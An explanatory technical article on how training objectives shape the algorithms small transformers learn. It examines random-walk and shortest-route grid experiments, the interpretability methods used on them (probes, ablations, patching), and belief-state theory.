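# How training objectives determine the algorithms small transformers learn

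## What are a training objective and a learned algorithm?

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences such as text, and almost all current language models are transformers. To train one, engineers choose a quantity to minimize, called the loss, and a set of example sequences. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until the loss is low. The *training objective* is a low loss on those examples. The *learned algorithm* is the procedure the trained network uses to turn an input into an output, and engineers do not specify it in advance.

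The objective does not obviously determine which algorithm a network learns. A network trained to name the next junction on a taxi route could store something like a street map, add up the turns taken so far, or repeat patterns that usually worked in the training data. On familiar routes, all three might give the same answers. To find out which kind of training produces which algorithm, researchers train small transformers in artificial worlds, such as a 4×4 grid of named places. They know the true layout of these worlds, so they can compare the network's internals with it.

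### Inside a transformer

Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, set out the computation step by step. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary text, and place names and directions in a grid experiment. The network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds another that encodes the token's position in the sequence. The resulting vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, has twelve layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called a *hidden state*.

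Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. It computes from the current token's hidden state a query vector q, and from each token t in the context a key vector kₜ and a value vector vₜ. The match between query and key sets the weight of that token:

αₜ = exp(q·kₜ / √d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query vector, and the output of attention is the weighted sum Σₜ αₜvₜ. In a *decoder-only* transformer, the kind used for predicting text, these sums run only over the current token and earlier ones. The second part is a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which transforms each token's hidden state separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, write the whole layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

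h′ = h + Attention(h), then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so later layers can use what earlier layers computed. For example, if layer 7 computes a position on a grid, layer 8 can use that position. After the last layer, the network converts each hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Training by next-token prediction compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The loss is the cross-entropy, also known as log loss:

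L = − Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A correct token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, about 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. During training, the earlier tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁ always come from the training data, not from the model's own output. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) uses the usual name for this, *teacher forcing*. When the trained model later produces a route by itself, it has to continue from its own tokens, including any mistakes.

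### Four things called "the objective"

People often say that two models have "the same objective" because both learn by next-token prediction. That can hide large differences. Take a 2×2 grid with ab and cd in the top row and gh and ef below them, and a walk that visits all four places:

ab EAST cd SOUTH ef WEST gh

One model trains on random walks, and this could be the start of one. From gh the walk can continue NORTH or EAST with equal chance, so the best prediction gives each direction a probability of one half. If the next token is NORTH, the one after it has to be ab, and a model that has learned the layout can predict it with certainty. Every token counts towards the loss, even the first appearance of a place name, which no model could predict because the names are arbitrary.

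A second model trains on shortest routes. It receives the same walk, followed by a start, ab, and a goal, gh, and has to produce the shortest route between them. The answer is SOUTH gh, a single move that the walk never made. Only the answer counts towards the loss. A *loss mask* brings this about, by multiplying each term by a number mₜ that is 1 for tokens in the answer and 0 for all others:

L = − Σₜ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

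Both models learn by next-token prediction with the same cross-entropy loss. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained full-sized versions of both on 4×4 grids. Their set-up shows how much else can vary when the loss function is fixed.

| | Random-walk model | Shortest-route model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss function | Next-token cross-entropy | Next-token cross-entropy |
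| Loss mask | None; every token counts | Only the route counts |
| Task | Continue the walk with a legal move and the right place | Give a shortest route from start to goal |
| Training distribution | Random walks of 120 steps | Walks that visit all 16 places once, each followed by a shortest route |

The mask was used to keep the walk from making up most of the loss. The walk has sixteen places, while the shortest route that follows it on a 4×4 grid has about four on average.

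Below, "training objective" means the loss function and the tokens on which it is computed, which covers the first two rows. We name the task and the training distribution separately because these two models differ in three rows at once. If they use different algorithms, we can't tell from that result alone whether the mask, the task or the data made the difference.

### Maps, path-dependent computation and heuristics

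If we add one more move, NORTH, to the walk above, the correct continuation is ab, where the walk began. A model can produce that answer in more than one way.

A model with a *map* stores a position for each place, such as (0, 0) for ab and (0, −1) for gh. Going north from gh leads to (0, 0), so the model outputs the place at that position, ab. The route taken to gh makes no difference. Because each step needs only the current position and one move, we should expect the model to stay accurate on walks longer than any in its training. It should also work on a larger grid if its coordinates continue past the old edge. A detour should do little harm, because it ends at another position on the map, which has other routes leading from it.

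A model that uses *path-dependent computation* works out its position from the recorded moves every time. For example, EAST cancels WEST and SOUTH cancels NORTH, so a walk made of those four moves ends where it started. The arithmetic agrees with the map's, so both methods give the same answers on walks of ordinary length. Unlike a model with a map, though, this one has no stored position that could replace the record. Errors should become more likely when there is more to add up than there was in training, because the walk is longer, the grid allows longer straight runs or a detour has added moves. But a model that adds very reliably might make no such errors, and then its behaviour alone would not distinguish it from a model with a map. Telling them apart would require erasing the recorded moves inside the network and checking whether the model can carry on without them.

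A *heuristic*, or shortcut, is a rule that gives right answers on familiar inputs without representing the structure that makes them right. One example is "undo the last move". After WEST from ef to gh, EAST leads back to ef. This rule holds on every grid and requires no knowledge of the layout, but it cannot predict where NORTH from gh leads. Other heuristics depend more directly on the training data. A rule that never continues east from the fourth column works on every 4×4 grid but fails on 5×5 grids. On longer walks and detours, a heuristic works as long as the familiar pattern recurs.

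Real models can fall between these types. Baumgartner and colleagues place their models on a spectrum, and their random-walk model seems to rely on undoing the last move when the walk is short and on a map when it is long. A model can also combine types within a single answer. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to track the order of objects through a series of shuffles. Some of the models used a quick odd-or-even rule to rule out some of the possible orders, and a more structured computation to choose among the rest.

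The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in 1948 to explain experiments on rats in mazes. Rats that had explored a maze without reward ran to the food with few errors soon after experimenters put some there, which suggested that they had learned the layout and not just a chain of rewarded turns. For a transformer, the term means only an internal representation of places and their connections that the model uses to choose its output. This is the spatial case of a belief state, a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does.

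### Maps in the prompt and maps in the weights

In the grid experiment, every walk uses new place names. The token gh may be a corner in one sequence and a central square in the next, so the weights can store a method for working out a layout but not the location of gh. The layout itself exists only in the hidden states while the network processes the prompt. By contrast, journeys through Manhattan reuse the same junctions, so the weights of a model trained on them can store the city's layout.

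Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, show that a transformer's success at finding routes through a graph can depend on whether the graph is given in the prompt or learned during training. In their task, several arms of equal length branch out from a central node, and the model has to give the route from the centre to the end of a named arm. In the original version, each prompt lists the connections of a new graph with shuffled names, and transformers trained by next-token prediction fail even when the graph is small. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead used one fixed graph and trained the model on its individual connections and on complete routes to some of the ends. The model then found the routes to the remaining ends, even on very large graphs, though for those the training had to include each connection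 in both directions. They warn against applying conclusions from one setting to the other, and note that papers rarely make the distinction explicit.

A single model can also use both the prompt and its weights. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025), transformers received part of a larger graph in the prompt and had to find a route within that part. With a graph of 50 nodes, some routes used connections that were in the full graph but not in the prompt, which suggests that the model was still using connections memorised in its weights.

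### Probes, ablations and patching

Three methods supply most of the evidence about what goes on inside these models, and each has gaps that matter.

A *linear probe* is a simple model, trained separately, that tries to read a quantity from hidden states. For positions on a grid it has the form

(x̂, ŷ) = Wh + b

where h is the hidden state of a place name. Researchers fit W and b on walks for which they know the coordinates and test the result on others. A good fit shows that the hidden state contains the coordinates in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It does not show that the transformer uses them. As Barez and colleagues point out, a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads, and a probe may succeed by picking up something that merely correlates with the target. One check is to train the same probe on random labels; if it does nearly as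 well there, its success on the real ones means little. A poor fit is inconclusive too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes did, in several languages. The structure was there, but a linear probe could not read it out well.

An *ablation* removes part of the internal state, often by setting it to zero, to see what depends on it. Zeroing the hidden states of all past directions at the input to a given layer can distinguish a map from path-dependent computation, because a model that has already stored its position by that layer should work as before, while a path-dependent model should fail. However, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for a network and that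 ablation tends to push it into states it never normally enters, so some of the damage may be general disruption. Using the average value instead is slightly better. An unchanged output also doesn't prove that the removed part was unused, because other components can compensate. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, this compensation made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

*Activation patching* copies hidden states from one run of the model into another. Suppose one walk on the small grid ends with "ab EAST" and another with "gh NORTH". The experimenter saves the hidden state of EAST from the first run, then repeats the second run with that state in place of the one for NORTH. If the prediction changes from ab (north of gh) to ef (east of gh), then the copied state carries the direction of the last move and later layers use it, which is stronger evidence than a probe can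 give.

Copying a state from a run with the right answer into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If the output requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone doesn't restore the answer, although corrupting A alone breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring A alone restores the answer, but corrupting A alone doesn't break it. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts, and the result holds only for prompts like those tested.

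Patching only one direction within a hidden state can mislead experimenters in a subtler way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that the direction can combine two components: one that differs between the prompts but does not affect the output, and a dormant one that could affect the output but normally does not vary between the prompts. The patch then activates the dormant component, which changes the output through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use.

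No single method is conclusive, so the more convincing studies combine them. Li and colleagues worked out beforehand what results each candidate algorithm should produce. If a model tracked the shuffles one at a time through its layers, the share of positions at which a probe could read the correct order would grow linearly with depth. If it merged neighbouring shuffles into pairs, and then pairs into fours, the share would double with each layer. Each algorithm should also produce a distinct pattern of patching results, and a trained model has to match both the probing and patching patterns.

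## What do transformers learn from random walks and from shortest routes on a grid?

In the grid experiment, Baumgartner and colleagues used probes, ablations and patching to compare the random-walk model with the shortest-route model. They conclude that the two learned different algorithms, with the random-walk model using a map and the shortest-route model using path-dependent computation. The evidence for the map is fairly good, but the evidence about the shortest-route model is much weaker. The experiment also can't show which part of the training caused the difference.

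### Training the two models

Both models use the GPT-2 small architecture, and each was trained on a million examples on 4×4 grids whose places had fresh two-letter names. The random walks were 120 steps long because a walk needs roughly that many steps, on average, to visit all 16 places. The route model was given Hamiltonian walks, which visit every place exactly once. These reveal the whole layout and make it harder to find the answer by searching the text, whereas a long random walk would often contain the shortest route word for word, so the model could copy it.

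A 4×4 grid has only 552 Hamiltonian walks, even counting the two directions of travel separately. The place names change between examples, but the sequence of directions is always one of these 552, and it fixes the position of every place. A model could therefore learn rules about familiar sequences instead of a general method for working out a layout. The researchers kept some of the shapes out of training for testing, which should detect a model that has memorised whole walks but not one that relies on shorter stretches that many walks share.

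The training runs also differed in several technical settings:

| | Random-walk model | Shortest-route model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the loss, per example | About 240 | Fewer than 10 on average |
| Batch size (examples per weight update) | 16 | 256 |
| Epochs (passes through the data) | 2 | 12 |
| Weight updates in total | 125,000 | About 47,000 |

Both models were trained with the same learning rate, optimizer and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). If each name and each direction is one token, the random-walk model was trained on about 480 million predictions, at least four times as many as the route model.

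### How well the random-walk model predicts

In the main test, the random-walk model must give the next step, a direction and the place it leads to. Any legal direction counts as correct. On 5×5 grids, which are larger than any in training, the model gets 98.3 per cent of steps right. A model that always gave the right place but picked directions at random would make a legal move about 84 per cent of the time on such a grid, because inner places allow all four moves and most places on an edge allow three. The trained model makes about a tenth as many errors. It also completes every Hamiltonian cycle in the tests, a walk that visits every place once and then returns to its start.

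The model always predicts the right place when the researchers supply the direction, so its few errors come from choosing the direction. This choice requires no planning, because a random walk has no destination. The model only has to avoid moves that would lead off the grid. Baumgartner and colleagues, however, call the choice a "hard" decision that requires looking ahead.

Accuracy is 100 per cent after two or three steps of a walk, falls to 71 per cent at around 11 steps, and is above 96 per cent beyond 30. The researchers attribute the dip to a change of strategy, from undoing the last move on short walks to using a map on long ones. Undoing the last move is always legal and returns the model to a place already named in the walk.

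Their evidence for this is a quantity they call reverse bias. It compares the model's logit z (the score that it converts into a probability) for reversing the last move with the average logit for the other legal moves:

B = z(reverse) − average of z(d) over the other legal directions d

They measured B on 500 random walks at each length. It was 0.114 on the shortest walks, 0.029 at around 11 steps, and close to zero on long ones. A difference of 0.114 in logits is an odds ratio of e^0.114, or about 1.12. With four legal directions, the model would give about 27 per cent to reversing and 24 per cent to each of the others. This slight preference could still decide the answer if the test takes only the most probable direction. The paper's main text describes the heuristic as reversing the last move, but an appendix gives "don't go backwards" as the example. A positive B fits only the main text's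 description.

A bigger problem is that a perfect predictor would show the same pattern. After a first move EAST, going back WEST must be legal, but any other direction might lead off the grid. If walks start at a random place on a 4×4 grid, the correct probabilities for the next move are about 0.34 for WEST, 0.23 each for NORTH and SOUTH, and 0.21 for EAST. That gives a reverse bias of about 0.4, more than three times the measured value. As the walk continues and the edges become known, the correct bias shrinks towards zero. A model that keeps track of where it might be should therefore show a falling reverse bias, so the fall doesn't show that the model starts with a heuristic and later abandons it.

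The dip is harder to explain. On a 4×4 grid, even a direction chosen at random is legal about 79 per cent of the time, so 71 per cent is surprisingly low. The scoring may contribute, because at least four of the 16 places are still unvisited after 11 steps, and no model can guess the name of an unvisited place. If the test counts those names as errors, accuracy should fall once the model stops going back and recover when few unvisited places are left.

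Near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee a map that can be used for planning. In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (2024), researchers trained transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of sequence model) on random walks through rooms where different places can look the same. Both predicted the next observation almost perfectly but failed badly at finding shortest paths. Those rooms are harder than the grids here, where every place has its own name. Still, Baumgartner and colleagues tested their random-walk model on steps and loops, not on finding routes, so its high scores don't show that it would navigate better than the route model.

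### Where the route model fails

The route model scores 100 per cent on its own task, finding a shortest route after a 16-place Hamiltonian walk, but 0 per cent with walks of any other length. On 5×5 grids it finds 83 per cent of routes between neighbouring places, but its accuracy drops quickly with distance and reaches zero at seven moves. It finds only 3.6 per cent of routes from one edge of the grid to the opposite edge.

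These failures look like the result of a heuristic fitted to the training data, but the zero at other lengths could also have a cause unrelated to space. A table in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) lists GPT-2 as using learned absolute position embeddings, which means it adds one learned vector to the first token, another to the second, and so on. Transformers with such embeddings often fail on sequences longer than those in training, even on very simple tasks.

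Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, isolated the problem by training one-layer models to copy the token a fixed number of places before the end of a sequence. Training sequences had 8 to 16 tokens. Models with learned absolute positions were perfect at those lengths, but their accuracy fell to about 7 per cent on longer sequences, where guessing would give 5 per cent. Models that encode the distance between tokens were still right 83 per cent of the time at length 48. Learned absolute positions fail on longer sequences because a position that never occurs in training never enters the loss, so training never adjusts its vector to the task. Stretching or rescaling the learned positions after training did not help.

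In the route model's training data, the start and goal always occupy the same positions, because they follow a walk of exactly 16 places. A longer walk moves them to positions that training never used, assuming that the model started from random weights. A shorter walk moves them to positions that had only ever held part of a walk. The model could therefore fail at other lengths because it can't locate the start and goal, however well it has worked out the layout. The random-walk model didn't have this problem, because every 120-step walk also trains it on all the shorter walks that it begins with, and the researchers tested it on walks of up to 120 places. A third model, made by fine-tuning the route model on walks of 10 to 50 steps, scored above 97 per cent at those lengths.

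Position vectors are less likely to explain the 3.6 per cent on edge-to-edge routes, since the model does find many short routes on 5×5 grids. Edge-to-edge routes require four moves in the same direction, and a 4×4 grid allows at most three. A model without a map could fail because it has learned where the 4×4 grid ends, but a model with a correct map could also fail if it has learned never to output EAST four times in a row. The comparison with the random-walk model's 98.3 per cent is also uneven, because that figure is an average over single steps and random walks rarely cross a whole grid in a straight line. The route model has to produce a complete route, and one wrong move makes the whole route wrong.

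### How the models represent position

To see how the random-walk model represents places, the researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to read a place's coordinates from its hidden state. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 if the probe is exactly right and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average. R² rises from 0.15 at layer 1 to about 0.93 at layer 8. On a 4×4 grid, this means the typical error in each coordinate falls from about one square to 0.3 of a square. The low score at layer 1 serves as a control, showing that a linear probe can't extract coordinates from just any hidden state.

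Baumgartner and colleagues also report that the probe's x and y directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04, which they take as a sign that the model has a genuine Cartesian coordinate system. But we should expect a value this close to zero by chance, because GPT-2 small's hidden states have 768 dimensions, and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions typically differs from zero by about 0.036.

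Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, gives better evidence. By layer 7, the two main directions of variation among the places match the x and y axes of the grid, so position accounts for much of the difference between places and is more than a faint trace picked up by the probe. In layers 11 and 12, the grid breaks up into groups of places with the same legal moves. Each corner is its own group, the other places along each edge form a group, and the four central places form another. The set of legal moves is enough to predict the next direction, so it makes sense that the last layers keep this and lose the exact position.

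A later experiment by Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, supports this part of the result. They trained GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, on random walks through 3×3 grids, and it could also complete walks on larger grids, up to 6×6. In its middle layer, places that are close together on the grid have similar hidden states, which was not true of an ordinary GPT-2 medium trained on language. Places in the same position also had similar hidden states across many grids with different names. This is stronger evidence than the similarity between neighbouring places, which a model could produce merely by blending nearby tokens, because neighbouring places appear next to each other in the walk. Blending wouldn't consistently put north on the same side across grids. Spens and Burgess did not train a model on shortest routes,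 so their experiment supports only the random-walk half of the comparison.

The route model's hidden states look different. Baumgartner and colleagues found that it represents two places almost identically if they mirror each other across the grid's horizontal middle line. They call this a brittle form of compression that exploits the symmetry of Hamiltonian walks. However, they give (0, 0) and (0, 2) as a mirrored pair on a 4×4 grid, but if coordinates run from 0 to 3, the mirror image of (0, 0) is (0, 3). The pair would fit a 3×3 grid, the size they used for another plot in the same figure. If the route model was processing 3×3 grids, those hidden states may reveal little about how it works on the grids it was trained on.

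The mirroring can't fully describe how the route model represents the grid. A model that could not distinguish the top of the grid from the bottom would often go north when it should go south, but the route model makes no errors on its task. It must represent the difference somewhere, perhaps in dimensions that the plots leave out or in the hidden states of the directions. A probe might find it, but the researchers report probe results only for the random-walk model.

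The loss mask could also explain why the two sets of plots differ. In the random-walk model, the hidden state at every place has to predict the next direction, so training directly rewards it for containing the legal moves. In the route model, the loss ignores predictions made at the places in the walk, so their hidden states matter only if the model uses them to produce the answer. The model might assemble the layout in the answer tokens, and plots of the places in the walk would miss it.

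### Erasing the directions

The strongest evidence for two different algorithms comes from an ablation. The researchers take the set D of all direction tokens in the prompt except the last one. At the input to a chosen layer ℓ, they set the hidden states of those tokens to zero:

hᵢ = 0 if i is in D; otherwise hᵢ stays the same

They then run the rest of the network and repeat the test for each layer. If the model still depends on the recorded moves at layer ℓ, its accuracy should fall.

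They tested the random-walk model on loops, such as

aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST

where the next place has to be aa. The ablation erases NORTH, WEST and SOUTH but leaves EAST and the four places. In loops of 4 to 12 moves, accuracy is near zero if they erase the directions in the early layers, and it jumps to 100 per cent if they do so at layer 8 or later. By layer 8, then, the model has taken what it needs from the earlier directions. Layer 8 is also where the probe reads the coordinates best.

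Two-move loops, such as EAST then WEST, give different results. Accuracy is already 65 per cent with the ablation at layer 1 and reaches 100 per cent at layer 2. In layer 1, several attention heads (the parallel units of an attention step) attend from the last direction to the place before the current one, which is the right answer if the last move reversed the one before it. This is much better evidence for an "undo the last move" rule than the reverse bias, although it concerns naming the place after a reversal, not choosing to reverse.

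In the route model, accuracy recovers gradually as the ablation moves to later layers. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the model keeps computing its position from the recorded moves through all 12 layers and never stores it in a map.

I̶n̶ ̶f̶a̶c̶t̶ the jump at layer 8 does not by itself prove that the random-walk model has a map.

The model produces its answer at the last direction token, EAST in the example, which the ablation does not change. By layer 8, that token's hidden state may already contain the answer, aa. A path-dependent model that had finished adding up the moves by then would also pass the test. The case for a map therefore depends on both the ablation and the probe, which finds coordinates in the places' hidden states at the same depth. A more direct test would be to change those coordinates for one place and see whether the model then predicts a different neighbour.

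The contrast with the route model is weaker still, because the two ablations use different tasks. Completing a loop takes one prediction, the name of a place, whereas a shortest route takes several correct predictions in a row and requires the model to use a start and a goal that come after the walk. The route task may therefore need more layers whatever algorithm the model uses. Routes also differ in length. If the model stopped needing the directions at layer 5 for short routes and at layer 10 for long ones, each change could be abrupt and the average would still rise gradually. A test using only single-move routes would have been closer to loop completion.

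The ablation also does different amounts of damage, erasing 11 directions in a loop of 12 moves and all 15 in a 16-place walk. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the general disruption of zeroing, and replacing each hidden state with one from a different walk would help to show how much.

### Patching the last move

The researchers also used activation patching to find where the random-walk model processes a single move. They copied layer 1's output at the last direction in one walk into a second walk that ended with a different direction at a different place. In 97.4 per cent of trials, the model then named the place that lay in the copied direction from the second walk's own location. In 2.2 per cent it gave the first walk's answer, and in 0.4 per cent it did something else. (The paper gives the number of trials as both 1,000 and 100, but 100 trials can't produce 97.4 per cent.) Patching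 worked only at layer 1. Six of the layer's twelve attention heads could each transfer the direction in at least 60 per cent of trials when the researchers silenced the others, so the transfer does not depend on one specialised head.

Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that layer 1 performs the core spatial computation and that later layers maintain and refine the result. The copying results seem to be evidence against this. If layer 1 had computed the destination, copying its output should usually have carried over the first walk's answer, but this happened in only 2.2 per cent of trials. In nearly all the others, the copied state contained a direction, which later layers had to combine with the current place.

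It is also unclear how surprising the patching result is, because the paper describes the copied material in one place as the output of attention and in another as the whole hidden state after layer 1. Copying the whole hidden state is close to replacing the word NORTH with EAST in the prompt, which should affect any model that can follow directions. A path-dependent model needs the last direction as much as a model with a map does, so patching does little to distinguish the two.

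### What could have caused the difference

Suppose that the models do use different algorithms. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute this to the training regime, specifically to exploratory rather than goal-directed data. They describe their set-up as isolating the effect of the data's structure from that of the task. It can't do that for these two models, which differ in task, loss mask, training data and technical settings. The data alone differ in both variety and length. The random walks are far more varied than the 552 Hamiltonian shapes, and they cover every length up to 120 steps, while the route model always sees 16 places.

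The researchers tried other learning rates, warm-up schedules and optimization strategies and found only small differences in how fast the models learned, so these technical settings are probably not the main cause. The mask, the variety of the walks and the fixed length are much more serious candidates, because each could plausibly cause some of the route model's failures independently of the goal.

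The researchers acknowledge that their causal analysis concentrates on the random-walk model and that they have not explained the route model's failures mechanistically. They also note that they used one small architecture and one grid size, and did not trace how the random-walk model turns moves into coordinates between layer 1 and the later layers.

Training a few intermediate models would separate the main candidate explanations. One could learn to continue Hamiltonian walks with every token in the loss, which would keep the route model's narrow data but remove the goal and the mask. Another could learn shortest routes from the same data as before, but with the walk included in the loss. If coordinates appeared in this second model's hidden states for the places, the mask would explain why the original route model lacks them, and training on shortest routes would be compatible with a map.

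## Why would predicting random steps lead to a map?

Although the steps of a random walk are random, the current place alone determines which ones are allowed. From the top left corner of a grid, for example, a walk can only go east or south, whatever route it took to get there. The training text contains only moves and arbitrary names, so the model has to infer from them where the walk is. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, so a model that ignores the place has a higher loss than one that uses it. The best possible predictor must therefore compute something equivalent to the place, at least wherever the place affects the next token.

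Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, define formally what a model would have to know to predict the whole future. A vector bₜ computed from the first t tokens is a *belief state* if it is enough to generate the rest of the sequence with the correct probabilities:

P(xₜ₊₁, …, x_T | bₜ) = P(xₜ₊₁, …, x_T | x₁, …, xₜ)

Once you have the belief state bₜ, rereading the earlier tokens doesn't improve your predictions. On a grid with fresh names, the belief state has to contain the current place and the relative positions of all the places named so far. Early in a walk, it also has to contain the remaining uncertainty about where the grid's edges are.

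### How much a map lowers the loss

For the 4×4 grid, we can calculate how strongly the loss favours a map if we assume that the walk chooses uniformly among the allowed moves. Bits are the easiest unit for the loss, so we use log₂ instead of the natural logarithm.

A model that knows nothing about the past can do no better than give each direction a probability of one quarter, which costs 2 bits. A model that knows the position pays log₂ k bits at a place with k allowed moves: 1 bit in a corner, 1.58 along an edge and 2 in the centre. A long random walk visits each place in proportion to its number of allowed moves, so it spends a sixth of its time in the four corners, half at the eight other edge places and a third at the four central ones. The average cost is

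(1/6 × 1) + (1/2 × 1.58) + (1/3 × 2) ≈ 1.63 bits

Knowing the position therefore reduces the loss by only about 0.37 bits per direction. The reduction is much larger for names. Once the walk has visited all 16 places, a model that knows the names but not the layout has a loss of about 4 bits on each name, while a model with a map has none. At most 15 of the 120 steps in a walk can reach a new place, so at least 105 return to a place that already has a name. About nine-tenths of the incentive to learn the layout thus comes from the names of revisited places. The shortest-route model's loss mask removes this incentive from the walk.

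However, a model can get most of this improvement without any coordinates. A third of all steps reverse the previous one, so the answer is the name before the current one. Most other steps repeat a connection the walk has already crossed in either direction, so the model can find the earlier crossing and copy the name. A 4×4 grid has 24 connections, and the walk uses 15 of them to reach new places, so at most nine steps in the whole walk can reach a familiar place by a new connection.

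Those nine steps are the only ones where the model has to work out from the geometry that the walk has closed a loop. At 4 bits each, they account for about 36 of the roughly 420 bits for all the revisited names. The random-walk model of Baumgartner and colleagues did learn to handle such steps, because it completed every Hamiltonian cycle in their tests, and the last step of a Hamiltonian cycle is always of this kind. But this ability lowers the loss much less than one would expect from the number of revisits.

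### Why a low loss does not guarantee a belief state

Hu and colleagues prove that a model can predict every next token as well as possible without having a belief state. Their example is a language with just two equally common sequences, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so a perfect predictor can represent A and B by the same vector when it predicts that letter. This vector is not a belief state, because it doesn't contain the information needed to predict whether the sequence will end in A or B. The model still gets the last letter right, because it can access the first letter again when it makes that prediction. A second example shows that training a model to predict several tokens ahead doesn't guarantee a belief state either.

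*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar et al., 2025) traces the problem to attention. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a single state forward, so it has to put everything it will need later into that state. A transformer can look up any earlier token, so nothing forces it to compress the past at every step. A complete copy of the past tokens, which a transformer always has in its context, would satisfy the definition of a belief state.

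The grid has the same gap. After a place name, the model only has to predict a direction, so a perfect predictor could use the same final vector for all four central places and work out the exact position later, when it has to predict a place name.

### Do trained transformers form belief states anyway?

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small trained transformers. They generated the training data with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An ideal observer assigns a probability to each hidden state. If the row vector η contains these probabilities, the observer updates it after seeing token x by

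η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

In Mess3, a process with three hidden states, the possible belief states η form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear probe recovered this fractal from the transformer's final layer, even when the researchers fitted the probe on only 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input.

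A second process tests whether a model keeps information that the next prediction doesn't require. Mess3 can't test this because its next-token probabilities already reflect the distances between belief states. The second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ, and many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. No single layer contained the full pattern of belief states, but a probe could read it from all the layers together. Distances between the belief states that the probe recovered matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities, so the model had kept distinctions that would matter only for later predictions.

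This is weaker evidence for a single stored state than the Mess3 result, since no layer of a transformer reads all the other layers at once. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether their models use the belief states. They cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the second process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so low loss alone can't explain why trained models represent them linearly.

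*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) applies similar ideas to walks on a grid. The walks have 20 steps and must end at a fixed point. The models see only the first eight moves, without place names. Position and time determine the probabilities of the whole future, but predicting only the next step requires less information. Immediately after attention, a linear probe could read the position divided by the number of steps, (x/t, y/t), as well as log t. This held whether the walks had one possible endpoint, two possible endpoints or obstacles to avoid. Later in the network, the hidden states reflected the probabilities of the next step, which differ between these versions.

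Attention can produce x/t simply by averaging a walk's moves with equal weight, because the walk's position is the sum of its moves. In a one-layer model, each token has to recompute this average from the recorded moves because it can't read an earlier token's result. Deeper models have a similar limit. If a model finishes computing a position at layer 8, the next token can read it only from layer 9 onwards, too late to use it in computing its own position by layer 8. So a model may still do a good deal of path-dependent computation even when a probe can read coordinates from it.

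Recurrent networks trained on the same walks reached the same optimal loss without a separate stage for coordinates, so the architecture as well as the objective affects how a model represents position.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models rely on position when they learn something new. The researchers trained several kinds of network on random moves along a line of two to five places. With five places, every model's top prediction was always a legal move. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on many small data sets that gave each place a random label, 0 or 1. A model that relies on position should give the same label to all walks that end at the same place, and should not systematically give matching labels to different places. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 on the first property and 0.68 on the second,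 while an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

All the models were more likely to confuse two places if the same moves were allowed at both, as they are at the three middle places on the line. The last layers of the random-walk model on the 4×4 grid also group places by their allowed moves, although its earlier layers contain the places' coordinates. The models that Vafa and colleagues tested might also have contained the exact position in a form that fine-tuning did not use.

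### The board inside Othello models

The board game Othello is a harder test, because a move can flip several discs, so the board is not a simple sum of the moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. A nonlinear probe of its activations classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent when probing an untrained network.

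The researchers then altered the hidden states until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The grid experiment did not include this kind of direct test for a map.

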